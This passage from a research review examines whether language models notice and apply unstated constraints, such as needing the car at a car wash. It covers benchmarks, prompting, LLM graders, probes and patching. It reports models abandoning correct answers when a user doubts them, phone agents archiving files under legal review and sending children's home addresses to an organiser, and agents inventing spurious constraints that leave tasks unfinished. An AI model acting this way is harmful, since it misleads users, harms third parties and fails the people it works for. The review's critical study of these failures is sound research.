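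How the model described the task seemed to matter most. It had described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 successful answers, and as getting the person there in the three failures.

A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), tested the same instructions on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which recommended driving in all 100 runs. But when the instructions were part of a much longer prompt from an interview-coaching app, the model recommended driving in 0% or 30% of runs, depending on the user profile in the prompt. The longer prompt included an instruction to lead with specifics, which may have caused the model to answer before reasoning. In a separate trial with the app, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", then worked out that the car had to be there and ended by recommending driving.

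Neither study included a question for which walking was the right answer. A prompt that made the model recommend driving to every destination would have scored 100%, so the results don't establish that the structured reasoning made it more selective. The follow-up also didn't test Sonnet 4.6 without the structure, so the improvement from 85% to 100% may have come from the new model alone. And one question is weak evidence of how a model handles presence constraints in general. Sonnet 4.5 never got the car wash question right without help in Jo's test, but it satisfied the constraint in 69% of its answers to CORE-100's presence questions.

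*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses many more questions but has the same problem. All 1,145 items ask for help with something that can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refuelling an electric car at a petrol station, and include numbers that invite calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the task couldn't work and declined in 54.8% of cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%. These rates don't apply to ordinary requests, because the researchers kept items that a strong model had already failed. Adding a sentence that told models to check whether the task was feasible helped considerably. But a model that declared every task impossible would get a perfect score, and the researchers did not test whether such prompts made models reject feasible tasks.

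Such prompts look much less useful when scored on pairs. Li and colleagues tested three on CORE-100 with four models, telling each model to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, or to break the goal down into steps or resources. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model produced a statistically significant improvement in selectivity after correction for 12 tests. In that combination, breaking down the goal raised the selectivity of DeepSeek R1, already among the most selective models, by 0.041. The estimated effect was negative in six combinations.

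Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions raised its rate of over-applying constraints by about 5 percentage points and barely changed its accuracy when the constraints did apply. Li and colleagues attribute the second result to the model's already near-perfect score. However, nearly all its remaining errors were on presence questions, where it was wrong more than half the time, so a prompt that got it to take the car into account could still have improved its accuracy. The instruction to list necessary conditions seems not to have done this.

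A fourth prompt asked the model to imagine that the most obvious resource or place in the question was unavailable. Li and colleagues kept this prompt separate because it hints at the contrast within the pairs. The prompt raised DeepSeek R1's over-application by 31 percentage points and lowered its selectivity from 0.84 to 0.53. A test using only questions where the constraint applied would not have shown this, because accuracy on those questions changed by less than half a percentage point.

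An overall score can obscure the same effect. On HOB, listing the conditions raised the share of questions that Llama 4 Scout answered correctly in all ten attempts.

| Llama 4 Scout on HOB | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 questions | 51.2% | 57.8% |
| Constraint applies | 66.9% | 57.0% |
| Constraint removed | 28.4% | 58.2% |

An earlier version of the paper presented the overall gains on HOB as evidence that such a prompt helps. Llama's gain came from questions without the constraint, and it got worse at the questions the prompt was supposed to fix. GPT-5.4 improved on both kinds of question, by 10.6 and 12.1 percentage points, although the same prompt reduced its selectivity on CORE-100. The two benchmarks differ in their pairs, answer format and grading, and it is unclear which difference explains the conflicting results. The tests cover one wording of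 each prompt on a few models, and a different wording might work better.

### A grader that knew the constraint

Researchers often use a language model to grade answers, and give it notes on what each question tests. Li and colleagues checked what happens when both versions of a minimal pair are graded with the same notes, but the notes describe a constraint that applies to only one version. They had GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers to CORE-100 questions, after a program had established which action each answer chose. GPT-5.4 graded every answer twice, once with instructions that included the constraint, such as that a drive-through requires a vehicle, and once with only the question, the correct answer and the model's response.

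Without the constraint, the grader agreed with the program on all 480 answers. With it, the grader still agreed on the 360 answers to questions where the constraint applied, but on only 25 of the 120 where it had been removed. Of these 120 answers, 96 were correct, and the grader marked 95 of them wrong even though its instructions included the correct answer. The group was 80% accurate but would have scored less than 1%, and the models would have seemed to over-apply constraints almost every time.

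The grader made the same mistake as the models it was grading, but far more often: it enforced a constraint that no longer held. HOB's grader had a better chance of avoiding this mistake because its notes indicated when the constraint was absent. Even so, two people who graded a sample of the answers agreed with it on only 75% and 87% of the answers to constraint-removed questions, compared with 89% to 97% of the rest.

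This fault may affect other results. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) combines probes and activation patching with prompt tests on 100 of HOB's scenarios. It reports that telling GPT-5.4 to think step by step lowered its accuracy on constraint-removed questions by 47 percentage points. On CORE-100, where a program read the answers, almost the same instruction lowered the same model's accuracy by 0.3 points. The questions differ, but the gap is suspiciously large, and the study had a language model grade answers with HOB's grading prompt. One of its tables also lists an impossible accuracy of −0.02. Grading the same answers again without mentioning the constraint would show how much of the 47-point drop is real.

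## What models encode about a constraint and what they use

A model that recommends walking to the car wash may not have learned that the car has to be there to be washed. It may have learned this but not represent it while processing the question. Or it may represent it and still base its answer on the short distance. All three faults produce the same wrong answer, but they call for different remedies. A reminder may be enough for a model that has learned the fact but doesn't represent it, while a model that represents the fact without using it may need changes to its internal workings.

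Two papers from 2026 agree that models know the relevant fact but disagree about why they still answer wrongly. *BrainBench* (2026), a set of brainteasers, reports that models averaged 40% on questions with an implicit physical constraint. It concludes that models know a car must be present at a car wash but fail to activate that knowledge in context. Wrong answers alone can't show whether a model lacks the knowledge, fails to activate it, or activates it but doesn't use it. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, by Li, Krishnan and Padman, examines the internals of two models and concludes that they register the constraint but don't use it.

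### Four conditions

Li and colleagues tested two open models, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B, on 100 scenarios from HOB, the larger benchmark of hidden constraints. Each scenario has four versions: one where the constraint applies, one where it doesn't, one with an added sentence that states the constraint, and one with an added neutral sentence of similar length.

| Condition | What it measures | Pass mark | Qwen3-14B | GPT-OSS-20B |
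|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | How often a probe can tell whether the constraint applies | Above 80% | 94.5% | 88.0% |
| Symmetry | Difference in the probe's accuracy between the two kinds of prompt | Within 5 points | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Routing | Correlation between the probe's reading and the model's preference for the correct answer | Above 0.30 | 0.125 | 0.224 |
| Repair, constraint applies | Change in that preference after patching | Above +1 nat | +6.38 | −0.07 |
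| Repair, constraint removed | The same | Within 1 nat of zero | −0.84 | +0.03 |

For the knowledge condition, the researchers recorded each model's activity at the end of every prompt. At each layer, they trained a separate probe to tell whether the constraint applied, then tested it on scenarios it had not seen. Guessing would score 50%. The probes were most accurate at layer 27 of 40 in Qwen3-14B and layer 20 of 24 in GPT-OSS-20B. The symmetry condition is that the probe must be about equally accurate on prompts where the constraint applies and prompts where it doesn't.

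The routing condition holds if the model favours the correct answer more when the probe's signal is stronger. To test repair, the researchers used activation patching, copying the activity at the best layer from the prompt that states the constraint into the one that leaves it unstated. This should make the correct answer more likely. They also copied it into the prompt without the constraint, where the answer should stay the same.

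They measured each model's preference as a difference between natural logarithms:

preference = ln P(correct answer) − ln P(wrong answer)

This difference is measured in nats, and each additional nat multiplies the odds of the correct answer by e, or about 2.72. In Qwen3-14B, patching raised the average preference from 1.40 to 7.78 nats, equivalent to raising the odds from about 4:1 to about 2,400:1. On prompts without the constraint, the odds fell from about 5:1 to about 2:1. In GPT-OSS-20B, patching barely changed the odds from 1.6:1 when the constraint applied.

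Li and colleagues define a model as encoding a constraint without using it if it fails only the routing condition. Qwen3-14B is the one model that meets this definition. They call GPT-OSS-20B the "textbook routing failure", but it also fails the repair condition, and its routing result is close to the pass mark, with a correlation that reached 0.302 at one layer.

### What the probe may have read

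The probe only had to tell two sets of prompts apart, which it could do without detecting a constraint. Any model that represents the meaning of HOB's car-wash prompts will encode whether the errand is to get a clean car or a gift card. But it could encode that someone wants a clean car without encoding that the car therefore has to be at the car wash.

The probe may even have relied on prompt length, since the two versions of a HOB scenario differ by about ten words on average. An audit in *The Model Says Walk* found that only 4 of 100 HOB pairs met CORE-100's standards for similar length and wording. Testing on new scenarios rules out memorisation, but a probe can still learn that one kind of prompt tends to be longer or to contain certain words.

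The layer-by-layer results give some reason to suspect this. In GPT-OSS-20B, the probe was already 82.0% accurate at layer 2, which is enough to pass. It reached 87.5% at layer 4 and hardly improved after that. Early layers tend to carry information about individual words and their neighbours, so much of what the probe read may have been wording. Qwen3-14B looks more promising, because its probe improved from 81.5% at layer 4 to 94.5% at layer 27. The later layers evidently make some difference between the prompts easier to read, though that difference may still be the errand and not the constraint.

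Two simple controls could help settle this. Researchers could train a classifier using only each prompt's length and word counts. If it also scored 88%, the probe's accuracy would not be evidence that the model encodes the constraint. They could also train the probe on four kinds of constraint and test it on the fifth. If the fifth were closed shops, a probe that had only learned to recognize gift cards and clean cars would have trouble, but one that detected whether an action could work might still succeed. Ding and Zhang's probe for direction passed a similar test.

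Li and colleagues have some evidence that doesn't depend on the probe. For all 14 models whose written answers they tested, stating the constraint raised accuracy by 2 to 29 percentage points more than adding a neutral sentence did. But the added sentence supplies the constraint, so the gain doesn't show that the models had already encoded it.

### A weak correlation and two patches

The low correlations are the main evidence that the models don't use the information the probe decodes. But depending on the scoring, even a model that used the constraint perfectly could have a low correlation. The invented numbers below illustrate this.

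| Errand | Probe's reading (positive if the constraint applies) | Preference for driving | Preference for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wash the car | +2 | +3 | +3 |
| Collect a gift card | −2 | −3 | +3 |

The probe's reading goes up and down with the preference for driving, but the preference for the correct answer never changes. The paper's figures suggest that it used the preference for the correct answer for both kinds of prompt. It also refers to the "magnitude" of the probe's reading, so it may have ignored the sign, which would avoid the problem. Even then, distance, price and the wording of the options affect a model's preference, and could weaken the correlation in a model that did use the constraint.

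The patching result for Qwen3-14B is stronger evidence because it comes from changing the model's activity and observing the effect. However, the 6.38 nats are an average over all 100 scenarios, and the model already favoured the correct answer on average before the patch, so it is unclear how many wrong answers became right. It is also unclear whether the patch copied the answer along with the constraint, since the activity from the prompt that states the constraint may already include the answer by layer 27. The same may be true of Ding and Zhang's patch near the end of a smaller Qwen model.

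The patch had only a small effect on prompts where the constraint didn't apply, which Li and colleagues count as a success. But it should have done more damage there whether it carried only an answer such as "drive" or a signal that "the constraint applies", which would have been false on those prompts. Copying activity from an unrelated scenario would help to show whether the content of the patch mattered. The paper mentions a control with shuffled sources but gives no results for it.

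GPT-OSS-20B's result is harder to interpret because the researchers may have measured its preference too early. On prompts without the constraint, its average preference was only 0.046 nats, or odds of about 51 to 49. Yet it got 86.8% of these questions right when it wrote out an answer. The model may not settle on an answer until it has done some reasoning, in which case a patch at the end of the prompt would have little to change. The choice of layer may also matter, because the probe was exactly as accurate at layer 7 as at layer 20, but the paper reports patching only at layer 20, four layers before the end.

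There is therefore some evidence that Qwen3-14B has information it doesn't fully use. The paper extends this conclusion to hidden constraints in general, which is premature given that the evidence comes from one model and one layer.

### Results that depend on the questions and the grader

Li and colleagues also sorted their 14 models by type of error, subtracting each model's accuracy when the constraint was removed from its accuracy when the constraint applied. Seven models scored above +10 percentage points, which the paper treats as over-application, and two scored below −10, which it treats as under-application.

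The paper's CORE100 scenarios are not the validated CORE-100. Li and colleagues collected their data in May 2026, two months before the validated pairs existed. The same calculation on the validated pairs gives different results.

| Model | CORE100 (May 2026) | Validated CORE-100 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | +28.7 | +19.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +28.2 | +18.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +8.6 | +8.5 |
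| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +22.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.5 | +15.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −18.6 | +11.1 |

On the validated pairs, GPT-OSS-120B goes from under-applying the constraint to over-applying it. Nobody has tested GPT-OSS-20B, the only other model in the under-application group, on those pairs. The paper uses its two probed models to explain two types of failure, but at least one of those types may depend on which questions the models are asked.

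The two sets also give different results for prompting, and not only for GPT-5.4. The next table shows how much three instructions lowered accuracy on questions without the constraint, averaged over the four models that both studies tested: Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek R1, GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS-120B.

| Instruction | CORE100, graded by a language model | Validated CORE-100, read by a program |
|---|---|---|
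| Think step by step | 52.0 points | 0.6 points |
| List the necessary conditions | 46.9 points | 1.1 points |
| Break down the goal | 49.9 points | −0.2 points |

Another result strengthens the suspicion that the grading was at fault. Li and colleagues varied how much reasoning four models could do before answering. DeepSeek R1 has no such setting, and they acknowledge in the appendix that the requested amount had no effect on it. Its accuracy on questions without the constraint should therefore have stayed near the 76.4% it scored in the main test. Instead it was between 17% and 20%, while its accuracy on the other questions hardly changed. Something other than the model's reasoning must have differed between the two tests.

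A grader that treated the constraint as still applying would produce this pattern, as GPT-5.4 did in the audit of CORE-100 answers. Qwen3-32B assigned all the grades, using HOB's grading instructions. The appendix doesn't reproduce the instructions used for each test, so readers can't tell whether the grader was wrongly told that a removed constraint still applied. The baseline scores look plausible, so any such mistake probably affected only the tests of prompts and reasoning.

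Li and colleagues propose that the prompts do harm by making models mention the constraint whether or not it applies. They count a mention whenever an answer shares at least two content words with the written constraint. An answer containing "car" and "wash" could therefore count as mentioning that the car must be at the car wash. Their explanation also relies on the doubtful grades.

This removes most of the support for the paper's claim that prompting makes models apply constraints indiscriminately and so can't fix the problem. It doesn't affect the probes or the patching, which didn't involve the grader.

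### Correct answers that models abandon

Taking back a right answer is a simpler sign that a model has knowledge it doesn't use. Chang (2026) tested for this in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* with 304 short cases about the effects of an intervention. The model had to judge whether the reasoning in each case was valid, flawed or ambiguous. For example, a treatment can look harmful because sicker patients are more likely to receive it, and reasoning that ignores this would be flawed.

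Chang tested two kinds of pressure. The user either argued for the flawed reasoning, or said they suspected the answer was wrong and asked the model to think again, whether or not its answer had been right. Arguing for the flawed reasoning had almost no effect on most models. Asking them to think again hurt performance far more, although Chang's summary emphasises agreement with the user.

| Model | First answer correct | Final answer correct | Correct answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
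|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 61.8% | 87.2% | 20.7% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.8% | 84.5% | 12.7% | 64.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98.0% | 61.5% | 37.9% | 33.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.7% | 27.3% | 75.2% | 100.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 81.6% | 20.7% | 75.8% | 5.4% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers went from nearly all right to mostly wrong, although it received no new information about the cases. Missing knowledge probably doesn't explain the drop, because the model could hardly have got 96.7% right by luck. But it may have relied on familiar phrases instead of the causal structure, which would have left it little basis for keeping its answers. It corrected all its mistakes, but it had made only about ten, too few to show how reliably it corrects them.

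GPT-5.2 was much steadier, and the other four models are considerably older, so this weakness may be less common now. Chang did not compare the models with people. People also reconsider when someone doubts them, which is reasonable if the other person may know something they don't.

Chang also describes cases from pilot experiments in which a model's written reasoning correctly identified a hidden common cause, but its final label still called the claim valid. These resemble the car-wash reply that began "Short answer: Walk" and then explained why the car had to be there. Chang adds a second model, which isn't given the right answer, to check whether the label follows from the reasoning. If it doesn't, the first model tries again, with instructions to be sceptical and ignore hints from the user. Chang reports that this improved results on questions about what would have happened otherwise,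 which fits the view that the models had knowledge they weren't using. But Chang didn't test the parts separately, so the gains could also have come from the sceptical instructions or the extra attempts.

Some of the other errors may come from how much evidence a model requires before calling a link causal. Claude 3.5 Haiku rejected 60% of 50 valid claims that one thing caused another, and nearly all the invalid ones. It may have represented the causes correctly but required more evidence than the answer key did. Two people with the same causal beliefs can differ in this way too.

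### Possible, improbable and impossible events

A hidden constraint often makes an action impossible rather than just unwise, so it matters whether models distinguish the two. *Shades of Zero* (2025) provides 70 sets of phrases for testing this. The phrases in each set share an opening, such as "baking a cake inside", and their endings make the event probable, improbable, impossible or inconceivable. Baking a cake inside a freezer, for example, is impossible. Because only the ending changes, the phrases are much more closely matched than HOB's pairs, although a word such as "freezer" is still a cue.

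*Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) found directions in models' internal activity that separate one of these categories from another, such as impossible from improbable. These directions distinguished the categories better than the models' word probabilities did, and they also reflected how people sorted the events. This is closer to evidence of a shared intuitive theory than the constraint probes are, because it includes a comparison with people. But it doesn't show that a model uses the distinction when it gives advice. To test that, researchers could check whether the activity for "getting the car washed after walking to the car wash" falls on the impossible side, and whether shifting it further toward impossible makes the model recommend driving.

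Of the three relations, direction has the most evidence from inside models, mainly from Ding and Zhang's experiments. For thresholds, the closest evidence is Lorge and Pierrehumbert's ranking of adverbs from early models' internal representations. That ranking doesn't show the level at which a word starts to apply or an effect begins. The experiments on overshooting a target and on events with end points examined only what the models wrote or the probabilities they gave to words.

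The cake example could help researchers study both neglected relations. They could describe the same cake in ovens ranging from barely warm to extremely hot, and train a probe to predict whether it turns out well. If a model represents the threshold, the probe's output should rise sharply once the oven is hot enough to bake the cake. If it also represents the bound, the output should fall again when the oven is hot enough to burn the cake. Asking people about the same ovens would show whether they place the two changes at temperatures similar to the model's.

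## From a causal mismatch to a misread instruction or value

The argument that models will misread requests if they don't share people's causal assumptions has four steps:

1. Speakers leave out whatever their own causal model makes obvious.
2. The listener has to restore what the speaker left out.
3. A listener with a different causal model restores something else.
4. Acting on the wrong version defeats the speaker's purpose.

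Someone who asks a neighbour to water a cactus rarely adds that soaking it every day would kill it. A neighbour who believed that more water is always better could do exactly as asked and still kill the plant.

### What goes without saying

People notice when a speaker states the obvious. If someone says that Mary went to a restaurant and adds "She ate there!", the addition seems redundant, because people normally eat at restaurants. According to *Modeling individual and item differences in atypicality inferences with ACT-R* (2026), some listeners therefore conclude that Mary doesn't usually eat at restaurants, while others don't.

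Speakers also leave things out for other reasons. A traveller may not mention a visa because they don't know they need one, and a busy person may forget. A listener can't assume that whatever is missing was obvious to the speaker.

Language models often meet requirements that a prompt leaves out. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, tested three models on 60 requirements for explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, but 22.9% for requirements that apply only in certain circumstances, such as warning about bad weather. Hidden constraints are usually conditional in this way.

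Some evidence suggests that models and people differ about what is obvious. In *Hey, guess what*, Chi, Choi and colleagues (2026) asked 330 Americans and ten models how likely various events were, such as whether someone who thanks their boss means it or is in tears. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Of 28 combinations of model and method, only GPT-5.4 with reasoning scored above 0.4 for both typical and unusual events. Each human answer was the majority view of three people, so some of the disagreement may be noise. Knowing which events are typical is also different from knowing what causes them.

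No experiment appears to have measured a model's causal beliefs and then checked whether those beliefs make it misread requests. Existing studies show how often models miss something unstated, but readers have to infer the reason from the kind of mistake.

### Requests on a simulated phone

In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) gave 16 models 205 requests to carry out on a simulated iPhone. Each request had requirements that the user hadn't stated but would expect the model to meet. The model could inspect the phone's settings and apps but couldn't ask the user anything.

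| Kind of requirement | Scenarios | Example | Best pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reasoning | 70 | Silencing a phone during a medical appointment may require an exception for emergency contacts | 51.4% |
| Catastrophic risk | 56 | Deleting old documents should spare active projects and files with no backup | 50.0% |
| Privacy and security | 46 | Forwarding an email thread to a supplier requires removing internal comments about pricing | 47.8% |
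| Accessibility | 33 | Setting up video calls for a user with poor vision requires larger text and voice guidance | 48.5% |

GPT-5.2-pro did best overall, meeting every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios. On average it met 72.7% of the requirements in a scenario, so in many of the scenarios it failed, it still met some of them.

In one scenario, the user wants to listen to a podcast with a colleague, each wearing one of the colleague's AirPods. The podcast is already playing through the user's own AirPods, and the phone has never been paired with the colleague's. Its sound balance is 0.85, on a scale from 0 (fully left) to 1 (fully right). To pass, the agent has to meet four requirements:

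- The colleague's AirPods are paired and connected.
- Mono audio is on, so that each earbud plays the full sound.
- The balance is between 0.45 and 0.55, so that both people hear the podcast at a similar volume.
- The podcast is playing through the colleague's AirPods.

Turning on mono audio also pauses the podcast, so the agent has to restart it. GPT-5 passed in eight steps. It listed the devices, paired the colleague's AirPods, checked which pair was connected, switched to the colleague's, read the audio settings, turned on mono audio, centred the balance and restarted the podcast. Most agents did only part of this. In 89% of runs by 11 models, the agent turned on mono audio, but in only 11% did it also centre the balance.

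Even GPT-5's successful run is open to criticism. GPT-5 never restored the balance to 0.85, a setting someone might keep because of a hearing problem. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter treat failing to undo a temporary change as a mistake in other scenarios, but this run got full marks.

The pass rates are a poor guide to how models handle ordinary requests, because the researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. They also didn't test people or include matching scenarios without the hidden requirement, so the results can't show whether models infer the requirement only when it applies.

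### The right country but the wrong units

An unstated requirement can depend on who is asking. An American asking for a temperature probably wants it in Fahrenheit, and a French person in Celsius. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, June 2026) tests whether models choose suitable units when the user hasn't said where they live.

The researchers wrote conversations for users from ten countries, each ending in a question about a picture, such as the temperature or distance it shows. Some conversations contained clues to the user's country, such as the name of a French shop or a phone number in the French format. The researchers tested models from four families on 3,672 such conversations. In one test they asked the models to name the user's country, and in another to answer the user's question.

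After one clue, the best model in each family named the right country about 80% of the time, and after two it was almost always right. The models used suitable units 30% to 60% of the time without any clues, and this share rose much more slowly as clues were added. They could work out where the user lived, but often didn't use this when answering. Telling them to infer the user's background before answering largely closed this gap between inference and use in the larger models, but smaller ones still had trouble.

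People who played the chatbot's part also made mistakes, averaging over 85% on conversations with users from their own country and over 75% on those with American users. Some of the models' errors may therefore reflect weak clues, but weak clues can't explain why a model that names the right country uses the wrong units.

*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) describes a similar gap in fiction. Eleven open models played characters who heard speech in a language the characters didn't know. For at least 87% of scenes, ten of the models correctly answered that the character couldn't understand the speech. But the characters often used what was said anyway, about as often in scenes where the model had answered correctly as in the rest.

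### When the usual inference is wrong

A good listener also has to know when to stop inferring what a speaker left unsaid. People who hear "pick up the tall cup" look at the tall cup sooner if there is a short one too, because the word "tall" suggests a contrast. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes an experiment in which this effect disappeared when the speaker kept mislabelling objects and adding needless detail. Listeners evidently stopped assuming that the speaker had chosen the word for a reason.

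*When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, March 2026) tests whether language models adapt in the same way. A model builds structures from coloured blocks by following instructions from two speakers, Pia and Lisa. Each gives 20 instructions, of which 12 leave out a colour or a number. The usual inference is that the missing detail matches the previous structure, so "stack three blocks" after a blue tower means three blue blocks. This inference is always right for Pia but is right only four times out of 12 for Lisa. After each attempt, the model sees what the speaker wanted.

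In the first experiment, the models rated their confidence from 1 to 4. On incomplete instructions, GPT-5.1's confidence was 0.6 points lower with Lisa than with Pia, Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 0.28 points lower, and Claude Opus 4.5's was only 0.1 points lower. All three models' confidence stayed high when the instructions were complete, so the lower ratings didn't simply reflect a judgment that Lisa was a bad speaker.

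In the second experiment, a model could ask one question per instruction. It gained 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for a wrong one and paid 5 for a question. If p is the chance that the usual inference is right, the expected scores are:

guess: 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

ask: 10 − 5 = 5

Asking is better when p is below 0.75. For a model that otherwise builds perfectly, three strategies would give these scores on the incomplete instructions:

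| Strategy | Pia | Lisa | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 120 | −40 | 80 |
| Always ask | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Ask only Lisa | 120 | 60 | 180 |

A model couldn't quite reach 180 because it has to learn that Lisa is unreliable, but none of the three came close to that strategy. GPT-5.1 asked almost nothing and got 73.1% of all structures right. Gemini asked Pia 11.75 questions on average and Lisa 12, and got 85.6% right. Claude asked Pia 8.5 and Lisa 9.5, and got 89.4% right. GPT-5.1 had shown the clearest drop in confidence with Lisa in the first experiment, but never questioned her in the second. These figures are consistent with a sample of only four sessions per model, so Claude's small difference between the speakers means little.

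People adapted more, but not dramatically. In a related experiment, 40 of the 80 participants asked at least one question, although nobody answered their questions. Those 40 asked questions in response to 37.1% of Lisa's instructions and 27.5% of Pia's.

### What caused the failures

The argument about causal mismatch applies only when an agent goes wrong because its causal model differs from the speaker's. Many failures look like this from the outside but have another cause.

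| Failure | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The agent turns on captions on the phone while the lecture is playing on an Apple TV | It didn't look up where the lecture was playing |
| The agent turns on flashing alerts for calls, but they don't work because the phone is on silent | It didn't check for silent mode, or has a wrong model of how the settings interact |
| The agent inverts every colour on the screen for an artist who needs to see photos accurately | It may have a wrong model of what the setting does |
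| The model infers the user's country but uses the wrong units | It has the right information but doesn't apply it |
| The model questions Pia as often as Lisa | It misjudges how much each speaker's omissions mean |

In the phone scenarios, agents seem to have often failed to look something up. They made the caption mistake in 73% of the scenarios where sound or video was playing on another device. Gemini 3 Flash avoided it by checking where the lecture was playing before changing anything.

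The flashing alerts and the inverted colours are the most likely cases of a wrong causal model. Agents left the alerts useless in 67% of the relevant scenarios and chose the wrong way to invert colours in 56%. But many iPhone owners don't know how these settings work either. An agent that gets them wrong may share the user's false belief, in which case it lacks correct knowledge rather than disagreeing with people.

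The unbalanced earbuds case is harder to classify. If the agent never read the audio settings, it lacked a fact it could have looked up, but if it saw the 0.85 and ignored it, it probably failed to apply what it knew. We could ask the agent what a balance of 0.85 would do to two people sharing earbuds. If it answered correctly, a wrong causal model would be a very unlikely explanation.

### Values that depend on a person's concepts

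A person and an AI system could usually check afterwards whether an instruction's purpose was met, such as whether two people can hear a podcast. Values raise a harder problem, because what people value may depend on how they divide the world into concepts. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems and people must share the concepts they use to understand the world before anyone can try to align their values.

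For example, a parent may want a home free of toxic chemicals and think of each chemical as either toxic or safe, as many people in the Portland survey did. For a toxicologist, almost anything is toxic at some dose, so nothing matches the parent's concept exactly. An AI system with the toxicologist's model of toxicity might have no obvious way to represent the parent's wish.

The mismatch can also distort what a system learns from someone's behaviour. Rane, Sucholutsky and Ho (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, analyse this problem for inverse reinforcement learning, a method in which a system observes a person's choices and works backwards to what the person wants. If V is what the person values, M is their model of the world and a is their action, a system that considers both has to work out:

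P(V, M given a) ∝ P(a given V, M) × P(V) × P(M)

Suppose an owner never waters a cactus in winter. An owner who cares about the cactus and believes that winter watering would kill it has a 0.9 chance of behaving this way. The chance is 0.1 for an owner who cares but believes that watering always helps, and 0.9 for one who doesn't care. If caring and not caring are equally likely beforehand, the system's conclusion depends on what it assumes about the owner's beliefs:

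| The system's assumption | Chance that the owner cares |
|---|---|
| The owner thinks watering always helps | 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.10 |
| Both beliefs are equally likely | 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9) = 0.36 |
| The owner thinks winter watering kills | 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.9) = 0.50 |

A system that assumed the owner shared its belief in watering would conclude that a careful owner was probably neglectful. Rane and colleagues propose inferring the person's concepts and values together, and report experiments in which people do this when interpreting someone else's actions.

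The usual reply is that a system can predict what people want while reasoning in entirely different terms. The cactus example also supports this reply, because the system only has to represent the owner's belief that winter watering is harmful, not share it. Similarly, a model with full knowledge of doses could learn that the parent objects to any trace of pesticide.

This reply works best when the person's reaction is what matters, as in choosing a present, and less well when the reaction depends on a mistake. If the parent asked for water without chemicals, a system could predict their approval and remove the chlorine that kills bacteria, which would please the parent until the child fell ill. The system could instead predict what the parent would want after learning about doses, but it would have to decide how much the parent should learn. Even a short video changed people's answers in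 the Swiss experiment.

The disagreement therefore depends partly on what a system is supposed to predict. A system can predict people's reactions in familiar cases without sharing their concepts. But to act on a person's value in an unfamiliar case, it needs some idea of why the person holds that value, and it may not be able to learn this from a list of past reactions.

### A value or a surface preference

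*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested which features of a person's past choices a model carries over to a new case. In one example, a patient keeps choosing doctors who explain treatments thoroughly, and all of them happen to practise family medicine. An assistant could conclude that the patient values having a say in treatment, or just that the patient likes family doctors.

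In the benchmark, an imaginary user chooses repeatedly between two AI tools. One always combines a value v1, such as avoiding harm, with a superficial feature s1, such as formal language. The other combines a different value, v2, with the opposite feature, s2. The final question swaps the features:

examples: (v1, s1) chosen over (v2, s2)

question: (v1, s2) or (v2, s1)?

A model that predicts the user will choose (v1, s2) has followed the value. Across nine models and more than 100,000 answers, this happened 30% of the time. Every model scored below the 50% expected from random guessing. Telling models to follow the underlying value raised the average to 33%, while asking them to think step by step lowered it to 25%.

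The examples don't show which feature mattered to the user, because the value and the feature always occur together. Giving the models 40 examples instead of five made no difference, and logically it shouldn't have. One example in which the user chose a thorough heart specialist over a rushed family doctor would be more informative than any number of examples with thorough family doctors, but the benchmark never includes one before the final question. The benchmark therefore measures what models assume when the evidence is ambiguous.

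It is unclear whether people would assume anything different. When the researchers told people which value a user held, 91% of their predictions followed that value, but the researchers didn't ask them to infer the value from choices that a superficial feature could also explain. The nine models date from April 2025 or earlier.

Language models could get these low scores even with an accurate causal model of the world. A model could correctly predict how thorough explanations help patients and still misidentify why this patient chose those doctors. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models could match options to values accurately when told which values were involved, so the difficulty seems to be inferring the value from a pattern of choices.

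### Overlooking a constraint and inventing one

Overlooking a constraint can cause irreversible damage. In one group of phone scenarios, 68% of agents archived old documents without checking their review status, so they also archived files awaiting legal review. In another scenario, agents sent a sports tournament organiser the children's home addresses along with their names and ages, a mistake that would harm families who had not asked the agents to do anything.

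An agent that invents a constraint can leave a task unfinished. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) lists "spurious constraint inference" among the ways agents fail, along with abandoning a conditional request when the agent could have checked whether the condition held.

How cautious an agent should be depends on the cost of each mistake. If q is the chance that the constraint holds, an agent that can't check or ask should respect it when:

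q × cost of overlooking it > (1 − q) × cost of inventing it

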